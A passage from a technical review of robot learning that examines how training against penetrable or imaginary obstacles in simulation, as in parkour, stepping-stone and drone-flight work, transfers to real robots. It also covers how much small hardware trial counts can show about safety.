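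So most of the extra failures on hardware were not safety violations. Because the threshold is 0.5 m, a violation can occur without contact, and small errors in motion or sensing are unlikely to cause a collision. At that distance, whether the simulated obstacles were solid does not affect the robot's motion.

*SafeLoop* (2026) covers a wider range of hazards. Its system monitors a pair of robot arms for developing risks and can move them back to an earlier safe position. The part that decides when to do this was trained in simulation and transferred unchanged, but the part that recognizes risks in camera images needed further training on real images. Over 25 runs of each of three tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), hazards fell by about 78% on average, with no drop in task success. These results are for the combined system, so they don't show how much the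 simulated penalties contributed.

### What a few trials can show

Suppose a robot has the same chance $p$ of a violation in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of ten clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten clean trials rule out failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence (one-sided), but they don't rule out a rate of one in five. Five clean trials rule out only rates above 45%. It takes 59 clean trials to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

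| Trial | At the hazard's location | Trials with a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing a box, with planner | Nothing solid | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Quadrotor, separate flights | Virtual cylinder with a physical stand-in | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Quadrotor, 12-leg circuit | Virtual cylinder with a physical stand-in | 1 of 12 | 34% |
| Jackal, 500 trials | Real obstacle, scored at 0.5 m | 4 of 500 | 1.8% |

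The last row assumes that the 99.2% safety rate is a share of whole trials. The limits also assume that trials are independent, which is doubtful for the 12 legs of one continuous flight. They apply only to conditions like those in the trial, so ten clean runs past one arrangement of obstacles are little evidence of safety around another.

Running one policy many times also gives little information about the training method, because another training run could produce a worse policy. For each setting, As and colleagues trained five policies, which is better than one but still a small sample.

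Ten trials can be enough to show a large difference between two methods. If the methods in the box-pushing trial were equally good, a split of 8 successes to 0 would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. Violations are harder to compare because they are usually rarer than failures to finish. If one robot has no collisions in ten trials and another has three, chance would produce a gap that large in the first robot's favour about one time in ten.

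Choosing a policy by its hardware results weakens the evidence further. A policy that fails 30% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing ten trials in a row. If a designer tests five such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 13%. To correct for this, Tangri and Calliess divide the allowed chance of error among successive tests. In the simplest version of their scheme, the first test gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the sum never exceeds the allowed total, however many tests are run. If the total is 5%, ten clean trials in the first test would rule out only failure rates above 31%, and in the second only those above 38%.

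### What a violation count leaves out

Even an exact violation rate would be an incomplete measure of safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that after transfer a policy can keep placing objects accurately while exceeding force limits, or keep avoiding collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover from a mistake. A count of collisions would not reveal either change.

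Adding up a cost over time can also hide the worst moment. A drone that flies fairly near an obstacle for a long time may accumulate a higher total than one that briefly hits it. Tan and colleagues tested how often different scoring methods rated a flight with a collision as worse than one without. The total cost did so about 70% of the time, while a smoothed version of the highest cost at any single step did so 99.8% of the time.

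Like a fixed penalty per step, a count of unsafe steps favours speed. For their car, As and colleagues correct this by basing the cost of each step inside an obstacle on kinetic energy. Doubling the speed halves the number of those steps but quadruples the kinetic energy, so the total cost of the crossing doubles.

However, even this measure can understate a collision with a solid obstacle. Suppose the simulated car crosses an obstacle at constant speed in 12 steps, and its kinetic energy is added to the total at each step. If the real obstacle is a tyre that stops the car after one step, the car has no kinetic energy left to add. The real total is then a twelfth of the simulated one, although only the real car has crashed. A plain count can err in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example of the jammed gripper.

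## Real obstacles after a second round of training with solid ones

Testing what happens when a rotor hits a post requires a real obstacle rather than a virtual cylinder, and engineers who run such tests have usually trained the robot against a solid obstacle in simulation first. The robot starts in simulation with a hazard that reduces its reward but doesn't block it, continues in simulation with a solid version of the hazard, and then runs on hardware with no further training. The reward-only stage helps the policy get past obstacles where it would otherwise stay stuck, and the solid stage corrects any habits that depend on passing through them.

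A good result on hardware shows that the whole training sequence works, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the later training with solid obstacles.

### From motion planning to penetrable obstacles

The recipe borrows from *direct collocation*, a method for planning movements. An ordinary simulator computes each position of the robot from the one before. A collocation program solves for all the positions and forces along a path together, with the laws of motion as constraints linking neighbouring points. Its early guesses can violate those laws, for example by placing a foot inside a step, and the program reduces the violations as it improves the path.

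Zhuang and colleagues name direct collocation as the inspiration for their parkour training, and compare their penetration penalty to a version of the method that adds each violation to the objective it minimizes. A collocation program runs until the violations have almost vanished, but a policy trained with fixed penalty weights can still cut through obstacles. The second round of training rules this out because its obstacles are solid.

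Researchers working on robot hands had already tried similar relaxations. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action*, describe a method from 2012 called contact-invariant optimization. It first sets when and where a hand should touch an object, as if contact could be chosen freely, then gradually requires the hand's movements to produce those contacts.

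Zhuang and colleagues also credit Zhou and Held's (2022) *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, in which a robot arm had to grip a flat box from the side as it lay in a bin. The gripper couldn't simply move there, because the required position overlapped the surface under the box. Zhou and Held placed six marker points on an imaginary gripper in that position. Each marker below the surface lowered the reward in proportion to its depth. The robot could raise the markers only by tipping the box up, and it learned to do this by pushing the box against the bin's wall. Without the penalty, the robot more often got stuck with its gripper near the target and the box still flat.

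The penalty applied to an imaginary gripper rather than the robot's body, so it taught the robot to move an object, not to avoid one. The policy still worked on a real arm, where it gripped and lifted the object 78% of the time over ten test cases with ten attempts each, compared with 33% for a policy trained without varied physics.

### Climbing a step that isn't solid yet

Zhuang and colleagues trained a separate expert policy for each parkour skill. Their penalty, described earlier, multiplies the robot's forward speed by a sum over the sample points inside the obstacle. For climbing, they set both constants in the sum to 0.01, so at 1 m/s a point 10 cm inside the obstacle adds 0.011 to the penalty at each time step.

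That is small compared with what the robot loses by stopping. If the target speed is 1 m/s, a robot that stands still in front of the step loses 1 unit of reward per time step for missing that speed. Ignoring energy use, walking through the step earns more than standing still, unless about 90 or more points are 10 cm deep. The penalty may therefore be too weak to keep the robot out of the step, but in this recipe it doesn't have to do so, because the step later becomes solid. It only has to make a shallow crossing earn more than a deep one, so that the robot gains a little each time it lifts its legs and body higher.

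Because of the speed factor, a robot that stands still inside an obstacle incurs no penetration penalty, and one that backs up inside it earns a small reward. Both lose reward for lack of progress, which limits these side effects.

The program also adjusts the size of the obstacles. Each simulated robot has a difficulty score $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets the obstacle by

$$(1-s)\,l_{\text{easy}} + s\,l_{\text{hard}}$$

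For climbing, $l_{\text{easy}}$ is a height of 0.20 m and $l_{\text{hard}}$ is 0.45 m, so a score of 0.5 gives a step of 0.325 m. After each episode, the score rises by 0.05 if the robot's average penetration penalty was below a threshold, and otherwise falls by 0.05. A robot needs at least 20 episodes below the threshold to get from the lowest step to the highest.

When the first round of training has nearly converged, after about 12 hours on one graphics processor, the obstacles become solid and training continues for another 6 hours. The program now picks obstacle sizes at random from the same ranges. It drops the penetration penalty, since penetration is no longer possible, and does not add a collision penalty. The robot earns reward for moving at the right speed, saving energy and staying alive. Knocking its shins on a step reduces its reward only by affecting its speed and energy use.

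So the solid stage trains the robot to get past obstacles rather than to avoid touching them. That suits climbing, which requires contact, but the hip and shoulder motors lose the direct protection that denser sample points gave them in the earlier stage.

The experts receive the obstacle's exact distance and size, which a real robot doesn't have. Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained a single policy to imitate all the experts using images from a depth camera, again among solid simulated obstacles. In simulation, this policy succeeded in 86% of climbs and 80% of leaps, slightly below the experts' 95% and 82%. The drop was larger for squeezing through slits, from 100% to 73%.

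### How much the penetrable stage helped

The experts trained only against solid obstacles scored 0% on climbing and leaping. Zhuang and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for reaching states that the robot finds hard to predict, a standard remedy for policies that get stuck, but those robots made no progress on the two skills either. On squeezing through slits, the experts trained only against solid obstacles scored 86%, compared with 100% for the full recipe. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 100 trials per run.

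The zeros may overstate the value of penetrability. The program raised the difficulty according to how little a robot penetrated the obstacles, and solid obstacles allow no penetration to measure. The robots that skipped the penetrable stage may therefore also have missed that gradual increase, although their tracks still ran from easier obstacles to harder ones.

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can learn parkour without ever passing through an obstacle. Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, trained on solid terrain from the start, with gradually harder obstacles and explicit limits on joint torques, unwanted contacts and other risks. It learned to climb, leap and crawl, and on hardware it cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height of 26 cm, although its motors are much weaker for its weight than those of the robots in most parkour work. The reward,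 robot and learning method all differ from those of Zhuang and colleagues, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacles.

### Ten attempts at each obstacle

The hardware trials used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with ten attempts at each setting. It climbed a 0.40 m obstacle in 80% of attempts, leapt a 0.60 m gap in 80% and crawled under a 0.2 m barrier in 90%. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97% for the climb and the leap, and from 55% to nearly 100% for the crawl.

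The trained policy did better on every skill than both the robot's built-in controllers, which an operator helped by lowering or tilting the body, and a version of the policy without camera images. This shows that vision and learning helped, but not whether the second stage did, because all the learned policies in the comparison had been through both stages.

When the real robot failed to climb a high obstacle, it pushed itself back, took a longer run-up and tried again. Zhuang and colleagues did not program this behaviour, and they saw it in simulation as well. The robot probably learned to retry only after the obstacles became solid, because a robot that can walk through an obstacle never fails in this way.

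### Imaginary gaps, then real ones

Wang and colleagues applied the recipe to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. The first stage of *BeamDojo* is the flat-ground practice described earlier, with imaginary gaps a metre deep. The program places $n$ sample points under each foot and looks up the terrain height that the map's terrain would have there. The penalty is

$$r_{\text{foothold}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} c_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[h_{ij} < -0.1\ \text{m}\right]$$

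Here $c_i$ is 1 when foot $i$ is on the ground and 0 otherwise, and $h_{ij}$ is the terrain height at point $j$ under that foot. The bracket is 1 if the point lies over a gap. A foot hanging half over the edge of a stone therefore gets about half the penalty of one that misses the stone.

This graded penalty worked better than an all-or-nothing one. Wang and colleagues tested versions that applied the full penalty once 30%, 50% or 70% of the points were off the stone. On stepping stones of medium difficulty, 11% to 14% of the sample points landed outside the stones with these versions, compared with 8% with the graded penalty.

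The foothold penalty arrives only when a foot lands, while rewards for speed, posture and smooth movement arrive at every step. A standard training program uses a *critic*, a network that predicts the future return, and compares it with what the robot then collects. The difference, called the *advantage*, indicates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When one critic handles all the rewards together, fluctuations in the walking rewards can drown out the foothold penalty. Wang and colleagues train two critics, one for walking ($A_1$) and one for footholds ($A_2$), and combine their advantages:

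$$A = 1.0\,\frac{A_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + 0.25\,\frac{A_2-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each advantage over the batch of recorded steps.

With this rescaling, the size of the foothold penalty no longer matters. If a designer made every foothold penalty a hundred times larger, $A_2$, $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ would all grow by the same factor and the fraction would stay the same. The designer instead chooses the weight, which is 0.25 here. This follows from the formula, though Wang and colleagues present the two critics mainly as a way to handle rare rewards.

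In the second stage, the gaps are real and a misstep ends the episode. Wang and colleagues still keep their penalty, unlike Zhuang and colleagues. This makes sense because a foot can land partly off a stone without the robot falling.

To test the first stage, they trained other policies with real gaps in both rounds. Because every policy had two rounds of training, the comparison separates the effect of the imaginary gaps from that of extra practice. The table gives success rates in simulation on the hardest terrain, averaged over three policies with 100 episodes per policy.

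| Training | Stepping stones | Balance beams | Stepping beams | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary gaps first, two critics | 91.67% | 94.33% | 97.67% | 94.33% |
| Real gaps throughout, two critics | 42.00% | 51.00% | 87.33% | 93.00% |
| Imaginary gaps first, one critic | 55.67% | 70.33% | 94.67% | 94.33% |
| Real gaps throughout, one critic | 0.33% | 0.67% | 82.00% | 31.00% |

Imaginary gaps made the largest difference on stepping stones and balance beams, where a robot is most likely to fall before it has learned anything. On the terrain with only wide gaps, they added about one percentage point when the robot already had two critics. Another table in the same paper lists 82.33% instead of 91.67% for what appears to be the same test, but both figures are about twice the 42% achieved without the first stage.

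The comparison in *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) is harder to interpret. It removes whole stages from a humanoid's training, none of which used penetrable obstacles. Success fell to between 0% and 41% without the second stage and to between 80% and 100% without the third. But the shortened versions also had less training in total, which the paper acknowledges could account for some of the loss.

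### When the map is wrong

The real G1 builds its height map from laser scans, and the map contains errors that the simulator's map does not. Wang and colleagues therefore added several kinds of error during training. They shifted all the heights by up to 3 cm, added noise to each one, tilted the map slightly, and rotated it by up to 0.2 radians (about 11°). They sometimes made stones look wider, because processing a laser scan tends to blur edges. They also sometimes repeated an old map to imitate a delay.

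A rotation error of 0.2 radians shifts a stone 45 cm away by 9 cm on the map. The real stones were 20 cm wide, so a foot aimed at the centre of the misplaced stone would land almost on the real stone's edge.

Wang and colleagues built four courses and ran the robot five times on each, then repeated the runs with a policy trained without map noise.

| Real course | With map noise | 95% interval | Without map noise | 95% interval |
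|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 4 of 5 | 28–99% | 1 of 5 | 1–72% |
| Balance beams | 4 of 5 | 28–99% | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Stepping beams | 3 of 5 | 15–95% | 1 of 5 | 1–72% |
| Gaps | 5 of 5 | 48–100% | 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
| All four | 16 of 20 | 56–94% | 5 of 20 | 9–49% |

Five runs are too few to compare the policies on any single course, but over all 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction only about once in 800 times. The policy without map noise covered an average of 12% of the balance beams before it fell.

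Both policies had trained on physically simulated gaps, but one still failed 15 times out of 20. Training with solid obstacles is therefore not enough for transfer if the robot has learned to rely on a perfect map. Randomization can address this failure because the simulator contains a map that can be distorted.

A smaller test suggests the same. Wang and colleagues trained another policy to correct its heading continuously, which on the real robot meant relying on noisy estimates of its position and direction. This policy crossed the stepping stones in one of five attempts, compared with four of five for the policy without heading corrections. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten.

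They also tested speed on 2.8 m of real stepping stones, with three trials at each of five commanded speeds. The fastest speed commanded during training was 1.0 m/s.

| Commanded speed | Average speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| 1.25 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.04 m/s |

The robot's speed stayed within about 14% of the commanded speed up to the training limit, but fell 31% short at 1.5 m/s. In a separate test with different stone sizes and spacings, success dropped sharply on stones 10 cm wide and on steps of 55 cm, even for policies that had trained on them.

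### No hardware trial isolates either stage

Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their full training procedure on a real robot with the two simpler alternatives, which are training only with solid hazards and training only with hazards that exist as reward penalties. Those comparisons would help show what the robot learned from the penalties.

Deploying a robot trained without the penetrable stage would have been pointless for climbing and leaping, since it had failed every simulated attempt. A hardware comparison would have been more useful on stepping stones, where a policy trained with real gaps throughout still crossed the hardest simulated course 42% of the time. A higher success rate in simulation doesn't guarantee the same advantage on hardware.

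*BeamDojo* includes one possible exception. Wang and colleagues consider the flat-ground stage unnecessary for stairs and slopes, where the robot has plenty of places to step. Their real robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on stairs and all 10 on a slope, perhaps with policies that had skipped that stage. But they did not run matching policies trained with the stage for comparison.

Neither team deployed a policy straight after the reward-only stage or included this case in its tables of simulation results. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, never make their obstacles solid in training.

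Mao and colleagues offer some evidence on how a policy behaves when its obstacle first becomes solid. Their simulated arm has to pick up objects that lie too flat on a table to grip. At first the arm can reach through the tabletop. A virtual table starts up to 30 cm below the real surface and rises as the policy succeeds. The reward does not penalize penetration. They report that when the real tabletop became solid, the arm often kept trying to push through it. They had to add another stage, in which the policy could move the object with virtual forces that gradually faded.

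Mao and colleagues argue that earlier work avoided this problem because it penalized penetration at every step, so the policy adapted quickly once collisions returned. If so, the policy learns something from the penalties that it retains when the obstacles become solid. But they are explaining other people's results, and they did not run the same task with and without the penalty.

### Other ways to soften the first falls

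Later work often keeps the aim of the reward-only stage but changes the method. *Watch Your Step* (2026) trains a humanoid on stepping stones with real gaps, but applies an upward force to its torso equal to a fraction of its weight. The force lets the robot adjust a step in mid-air and land on a stone. The robot can still fall, so it experiences a milder form of a gap's physical effect from the beginning.

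*FootQuery* (2026) uses a similar assistive force and compares training with and without it. With assistance, the humanoid reached an overall success rate of 50% in training about 1,500 to 2,000 updates earlier, but the advantage narrowed later. On stairs 15 cm high, the policy trained without assistance succeeded slightly more often in simulation (98% against 93%). Assistance helped on the tallest stairs and platforms and the widest gaps. *BeamDojo* shows the same pattern, with the greatest benefit on terrain where an untrained robot can hardly take a step.

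Other training programs begin with easier ground. In *START* (2025), a four-legged robot starts on flat ground and regularly spaced stones, then moves to irregular stones and narrow beams. *PUMA* (2026) trains a four-legged robot on gaps, platforms and stepping stones of increasing difficulty "without any pretraining", then runs the policy on the real robot.

A planner can also supply some of what the robot would otherwise have to learn through missteps. *Walk the PLANC* (Dai, 2026) uses a simple planner to choose footsteps and rewards the humanoid for following them. *Physics-Guided Residual Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Narrow-Path Traversal* (2025) keeps two stages of training. The humanoid first learns to hit deliberately disturbed foot targets, then learns to make small corrections to the targets on a narrow path. The paper reports that the disturbances were crucial for accurate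 steps.

*SEA-Nav* (2026) shifts gradually from lenient to strict training. A four-legged robot moves through dense obstacles, and the chance that a collision ends the episode rises as the robot gets better at reaching its goal. Early on, it can usually continue after a collision and explore the rest of the course. Later, more collisions end the episode and send the robot back to practise the moments before contact. *SEA-Nav* changes the rule for ending an episode, whereas Zhuang and colleagues change the physics.

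In *BeamDojo*, Wang and colleagues show the robot a gap where the ground is firm and penalize it for stepping there. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) does the reverse. Its robot trains on stones and beams with a floor between them, but half of these floors exist only in the map. A robot that tries to walk on one of these virtual floors falls through, and the fall itself teaches it not to rely on ground that its map shows.

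### Keeping the penalty on solid terrain

Ziwen Zhuang, the first author of *Robot Parkour Learning*, went on to use penetration penalties differently. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, the robot first learns to walk on rough ground and then practises parkour on solid terrain. The virtual obstacles near risky edges are present at the same time as the solid ones. Their penalty also uses a different speed factor. It multiplies the depth of each point by that point's own speed:

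$$0.005 \sum_p d_p\, \lVert v_p \rVert$$

A point's speed cannot be negative, so the robot no longer gets a reward for backing out of a virtual obstacle. A foot that swings quickly into one incurs a larger penalty, even if the body is moving slowly.

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, extended this penalty to the edges of any terrain. A program finds edges by looking for places where two surfaces meet at a sharp angle, and marks a zone around each one. The robot loses reward when sample points inside its feet enter a zone:

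$$\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert \left(\lVert v_i \rVert + 0.001\right)$$

Because of the small constant, a foot at rest in the zone is still penalized, but only about a thousandth as much as one moving at 1 m/s. The penalty therefore applies mainly to feet that land or scrape near an edge.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to correct an error in the simulator. A robot trained to save energy takes short steps and tends to put its feet on the nearest edge. The foot holds well enough on a simulated edge but often slips on a real one. The team trained policies with and without the edge penalty and tested both in simulation and on a real G1, with ten trials on each terrain.

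| Terrain | Edge penalty | Simulated success | Share of foot supported | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | Yes | 100% | 0.77 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | No | 100% | 0.68 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Yes | 99.95% | 0.67 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | No | 99.82% | 0.50 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Yes | 100% | 0.84 | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | No | 99.94% | 0.21 | 3 of 10 |

The two policies had nearly the same success rates in simulation. At the deep gap, the policy trained without the penalty left only about a fifth of the foot supported on average, yet it crossed nearly every time in simulation. On hardware, it fell in seven of ten attempts.

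Across all the real trials, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 with the penalty and 17 of 30 without it. If the penalty had no effect, a difference this large in its favour would occur about once in a thousand times. The evidence for any single terrain is weaker. At the gap, the 95% interval is 44% to 97% for eight successes in ten and 7% to 65% for three in ten. Zhu and colleagues also used specialised policies for stairs on the real robot, so the simulated and real results may not come from the same networks.

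This is the clearest hardware evidence in this line of work that a penalty with no physical effect in simulation can make a real robot safer. It also fits the bound in *SPiDR*, where simulator errors matter only in states the policy visits. The penalty kept the robot's feet away from edges, where the simulated contact was least realistic.

But the stairs and gaps were solid throughout training, with or without the penalty. The robot learned from physical contact to step on the stairs and clear the gaps, and the penalty taught it only to leave more room at the edges.

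## Real obstacles after practice only with penetrable or imaginary ones

The humanoid that Zhu and colleagues tested had practised on solid simulated stairs before it climbed real ones. A more direct test is to train a robot only with obstacles it can pass through, so that the first solid obstacle it meets is a real one. Fan and colleagues did this with a four-legged robot, and a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did it with drones. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin went further by training a wheeled robot in empty space and adding obstacles to its sensor data after the drive.

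### Why the simulator needs soft obstacles

Fan and colleagues train a simulated Unitree Go2 to walk forwards at a commanded speed of 1.0 to 1.5 m/s. Each episode contains one obstacle. It either hangs 0.22 to 0.40 m above the floor, so the robot must crawl under it, or stands on the ground and is 0.60 to 1.20 m wide, so the robot must walk around it.

Their differentiable simulator uses the chain rule to work out how an early action affects a later reward. If $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, the effect of the first action $a_0$ on the reward at step $k$ is

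$$\frac{\partial r_k}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial r_k}{\partial s_k}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}$$

Each of the middle factors measures how much a small change in one state alters the next.

Stiff contact can make these factors very large. In this simulator, pressing a foot 1 mm deeper into the ground adds 52 newtons of force. Multiplying many such factors can produce an enormous number that is of little use for improving the policy. Fan and colleagues limit the problem with a friction model that stays smooth as a sliding foot comes to rest. They also apply the chain rule over only 12 steps, or 0.12 seconds, and train a second network to estimate the reward after that.

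The robot has to touch the ground to learn to walk, but it can learn to avoid obstacles without touching them. If contact with an overhanging obstacle ended the episode with a fixed penalty, a robot whose back was 2 cm too high would receive the same penalty as one whose back was 10 cm too high. Lowering the body by a millimetre wouldn't change the penalty in either case, so its derivative with respect to body height would be zero. With a penetrable obstacle, the penalty falls with every millimetre the robot lowers its body.

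In simulation, Fan and colleagues compared a policy trained with penetrable obstacles to one trained in episodes that ended on contact. The first could pass under obstacles with as little as 0.24 m of clearance, close to the lowest the Go2 can crouch, and around obstacles up to 1.0 m wide. For the second, the limits were 0.33 m and 0.58 m. Obstacles didn't physically block the robot in either case, so the experiment doesn't compare penetrable obstacles with solid ones.

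### A penalty that grows with speed

The program tracks 19 points on the robot's body. Whenever at least one of them is inside the obstacle, the reward for that step falls by

$$e^{v/\sigma}\sum_i \delta_i + 0.3$$

where $\delta_i$ is the depth of point $i$ in metres, $v$ is the forward speed and $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s. Fan and colleagues also weight the depths, by 40 for overhanging obstacles and by 10 for those on the ground. The constant 0.3 applies however shallow the intrusion is, which helps the second network tell a clean pass from a slight collision.

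The total penalty here is larger for a fast crossing than for a slow one, whereas under Zhuang and colleagues' penalty the two totals are the same. At 1.5 m/s the robot spends two-thirds as many steps inside the obstacle as at 1.0 m/s, but the depth penalty for each step is 2.7 times as large, so the total is about 1.8 times as large.

The speed factor means the robot could also reduce the penalty by slowing down. Fan and colleagues therefore use a *stop-gradient*. The program computes the penalty with the true speed but treats that speed as a fixed number when it works out how to improve the policy. The resulting updates push the policy towards moving the body out of the obstacle and leave out the direct benefit of braking. Without the stop-gradient, the robot needed a clearance of at least 0.34 m and could get around obstacles only up to 0.85 m wide.

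With these weights, the robot earns much more reward by avoiding an obstacle than by colliding with it. Lowering the body by 10 cm reduces the reward by 0.4 per step, because the robot is penalized for leaving its normal height. At 1.2 m/s, a single point 1 cm inside an overhanging obstacle reduces the reward by about 4.7 per step.

Once every point is outside the obstacle, the penalty does nothing to keep the robot clear of it. Fan and colleagues also tried a penalty for being near the obstacle, which had worked for Hao's gripper, but it lowered the success rate for both kinds of obstacle. They explain that a robot has to stay close to the surface to get through a tight space. Hao's gripper had enough room to keep a wide margin.

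A heavier penalty didn't reliably help either. The supplement gives the hardest obstacle that each policy could pass in at least 90% of simulated attempts:

| Obstacle | Weight on depth | Hardest obstacle passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overhanging | 20 | 0.25 m clearance |
| Overhanging | 40 | 0.24 m clearance |
| Overhanging | 60 | 0.24 m clearance |
| On the ground | 5 | 0.70 m wide |
| On the ground | 10 | 1.00 m wide |
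| On the ground | 15 | 0.90 m wide |

Halving $\sigma$ to strengthen the speed factor also made the results worse, with limits of 0.29 m and 0.90 m. Massiani and colleagues expected the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and these results are consistent with that.

Penetrable obstacles don't require a differentiable simulator. Fan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using the same obstacles and rewards. PPO needed 67 million simulated steps before its avoidance rate levelled off, compared with 16 million for their own method, but it finished in 166 minutes rather than their method's 344 because each step took much less computing. The PPO policy followed the commanded speed less steadily and failed on easier obstacles. They compared the methods only in simulation, so the results don't show which policy would transfer better.

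### From exact positions to a depth camera

Like Zhuang and colleagues' experts, the policy trained with the penalty needs the obstacle's exact position and size. Fan and colleagues therefore use it as a *teacher*. A second policy, the *student*, learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from a 64-by-64-pixel depth image and readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors.

If the student only watched the teacher, it would get no practice correcting its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues use DAgger, a method that gradually hands control to the student during training. Throughout, the student learns to match the teacher's action, including in situations caused by the student's own errors.

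The student lost some ability in tight spaces. In simulation, it matched the teacher on ground obstacles up to 0.9 m wide and under clearances down to 0.28 m. At clearances from 0.27 m down to 0.24 m, its success rate fell, while the teacher still passed reliably.

On the robot, the student runs only near obstacles, and an ordinary walking policy runs the rest of the time. Another network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from the depth image. When the estimate falls below 0.6 m, the program switches to the student, blending the two policies' commands over 30 control steps. At the simulator's control rate of 100 steps per second, a robot walking at 1.2 m/s covers 36 cm during the blend, leaving 24 cm to the obstacle.

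Measuring the nearest point in the image wouldn't work, because the ground in front of the robot is usually only about 0.5 m away. Fan and colleagues trained the switching network partly on real depth images before the trials, but the avoidance itself came from simulation.

Fan and colleagues describe no later round of training against solid obstacles. They don't say whether the obstacles were still penetrable while the student was learning, but the teacher it copied had learned with penetrable ones.

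### The Go2 among real obstacles

The robot avoided the ground obstacles in all five indoor trials. In another five trials, it had to crawl under two obstacles in a row, with clearances of 0.38 m and then 0.27 m. It succeeded four times and hit the lower obstacle once.

Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to the student's imperfect copying and partly to differences between real and simulated depth images. The first explanation may be enough. In simulation, the student's success rate began to fall at a clearance of 0.27 m, so one failure in five could have happened there too and isn't clear evidence that performance dropped in the move to hardware.

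Outdoors, the robot crawled under a chair, walked around pillars and trees, and passed two obstacles in a row on grass. It also avoided obstacles that people placed in front of it as it walked. Fan and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no trial counts. One moving-obstacle run, with an irregularly shaped chair, required about two more hours of training.

These trials show that a robot can avoid real obstacles after learning from a teacher that could walk through obstacles. They don't show whether a later round of training with solid obstacles would have prevented the collision, because Fan and colleagues didn't train a policy that way for comparison.

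### Drones that could fly through trees

Fan and colleagues built on work by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who trained drones to fly fast through cluttered spaces. They described the work in *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues simulate the drone as a single moving point. The simulator computes its motion from thrust and air drag and does not model collisions. The obstacles are randomly placed planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders. They affect training only by appearing in the drone's simulated depth images and by adding to the *loss*, the total that training tries to minimize. Zhang and colleagues describe no later stage with solid obstacles.

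The obstacle part of the loss depends on the clearance $c$ between the drone's outer edge and the nearest surface, and on the speed $v_c$ at which the drone is approaching that surface:

$$v_c\left[\max(1-c,\,0)^2 + 2.5\,\ln\left(1+e^{-32c}\right)\right]$$

The 2024 version prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would make the second term grow as the drone moved away.

The first term starts at a clearance of 1 m and rises gently as the drone gets closer. The second is negligible until the drone almost touches the obstacle, then rises steeply. At an approach speed of 1 m/s, the sum is 0.25 at a clearance of half a metre, 0.9 at 10 cm and 9.3 when the drone's edge overlaps the obstacle by 10 cm. A drone moving away incurs no penalty. The clearance accounts for the drone's radius, so this formula avoids the weakness of Hao's collision check, which ignored the gripper's size.

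Without stiff contact, the chain-rule calculation is much more stable, but its result can still grow too large over a ten-second flight. Zhang and colleagues shrink each factor slightly, so that the effect of an action on a collision one second later counts for about 40% of its full value, and three seconds later for about 6%. This also keeps training from adjusting the drone's earlier actions in response to obstacles it couldn't yet see.

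The researchers modelled motion in open air more carefully than contact with obstacles. According to the supplement to *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, they matched the simulator's control delay to six seconds of real flight data and its air drag to one minute of such data. Drag was significant, slowing the real drone by more than 5 m/s every second at speeds above 9 m/s. The simulator was therefore fairly accurate wherever a successful drone would fly. It was badly wrong only inside obstacles, where errors matter least according to the earlier argument about missing contact forces.

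The real drone weighed 365 g and carried a depth camera and a $21 computer. The drone reduced each depth image to 16 by 12 cells and kept the nearest point in each small group of pixels, so a thin branch was less likely to disappear. Without further training, Zhang and colleagues flew it in forests, city parks and indoor spaces that were new to it, reaching up to 20 m/s in one forest. It also avoided a closing gate and a swinging obstacle, although all the obstacles in its training were stationary.

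The clearest trial counts come from a course with boxes and trees, where Zhang and colleagues flew the drone ten times each at target speeds of 4, 7 and 10 m/s. One version of the policy had no measurement of the drone's speed or position and had to infer its motion from the images and earlier commands. It reached the far side without a crash in all 30 flights. If the three speeds were equally risky, this rules out crash rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. The ten flights at 10 m/s are much weaker evidence on their own.

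The 90% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a comparison with earlier methods in simulation, not from real flights.

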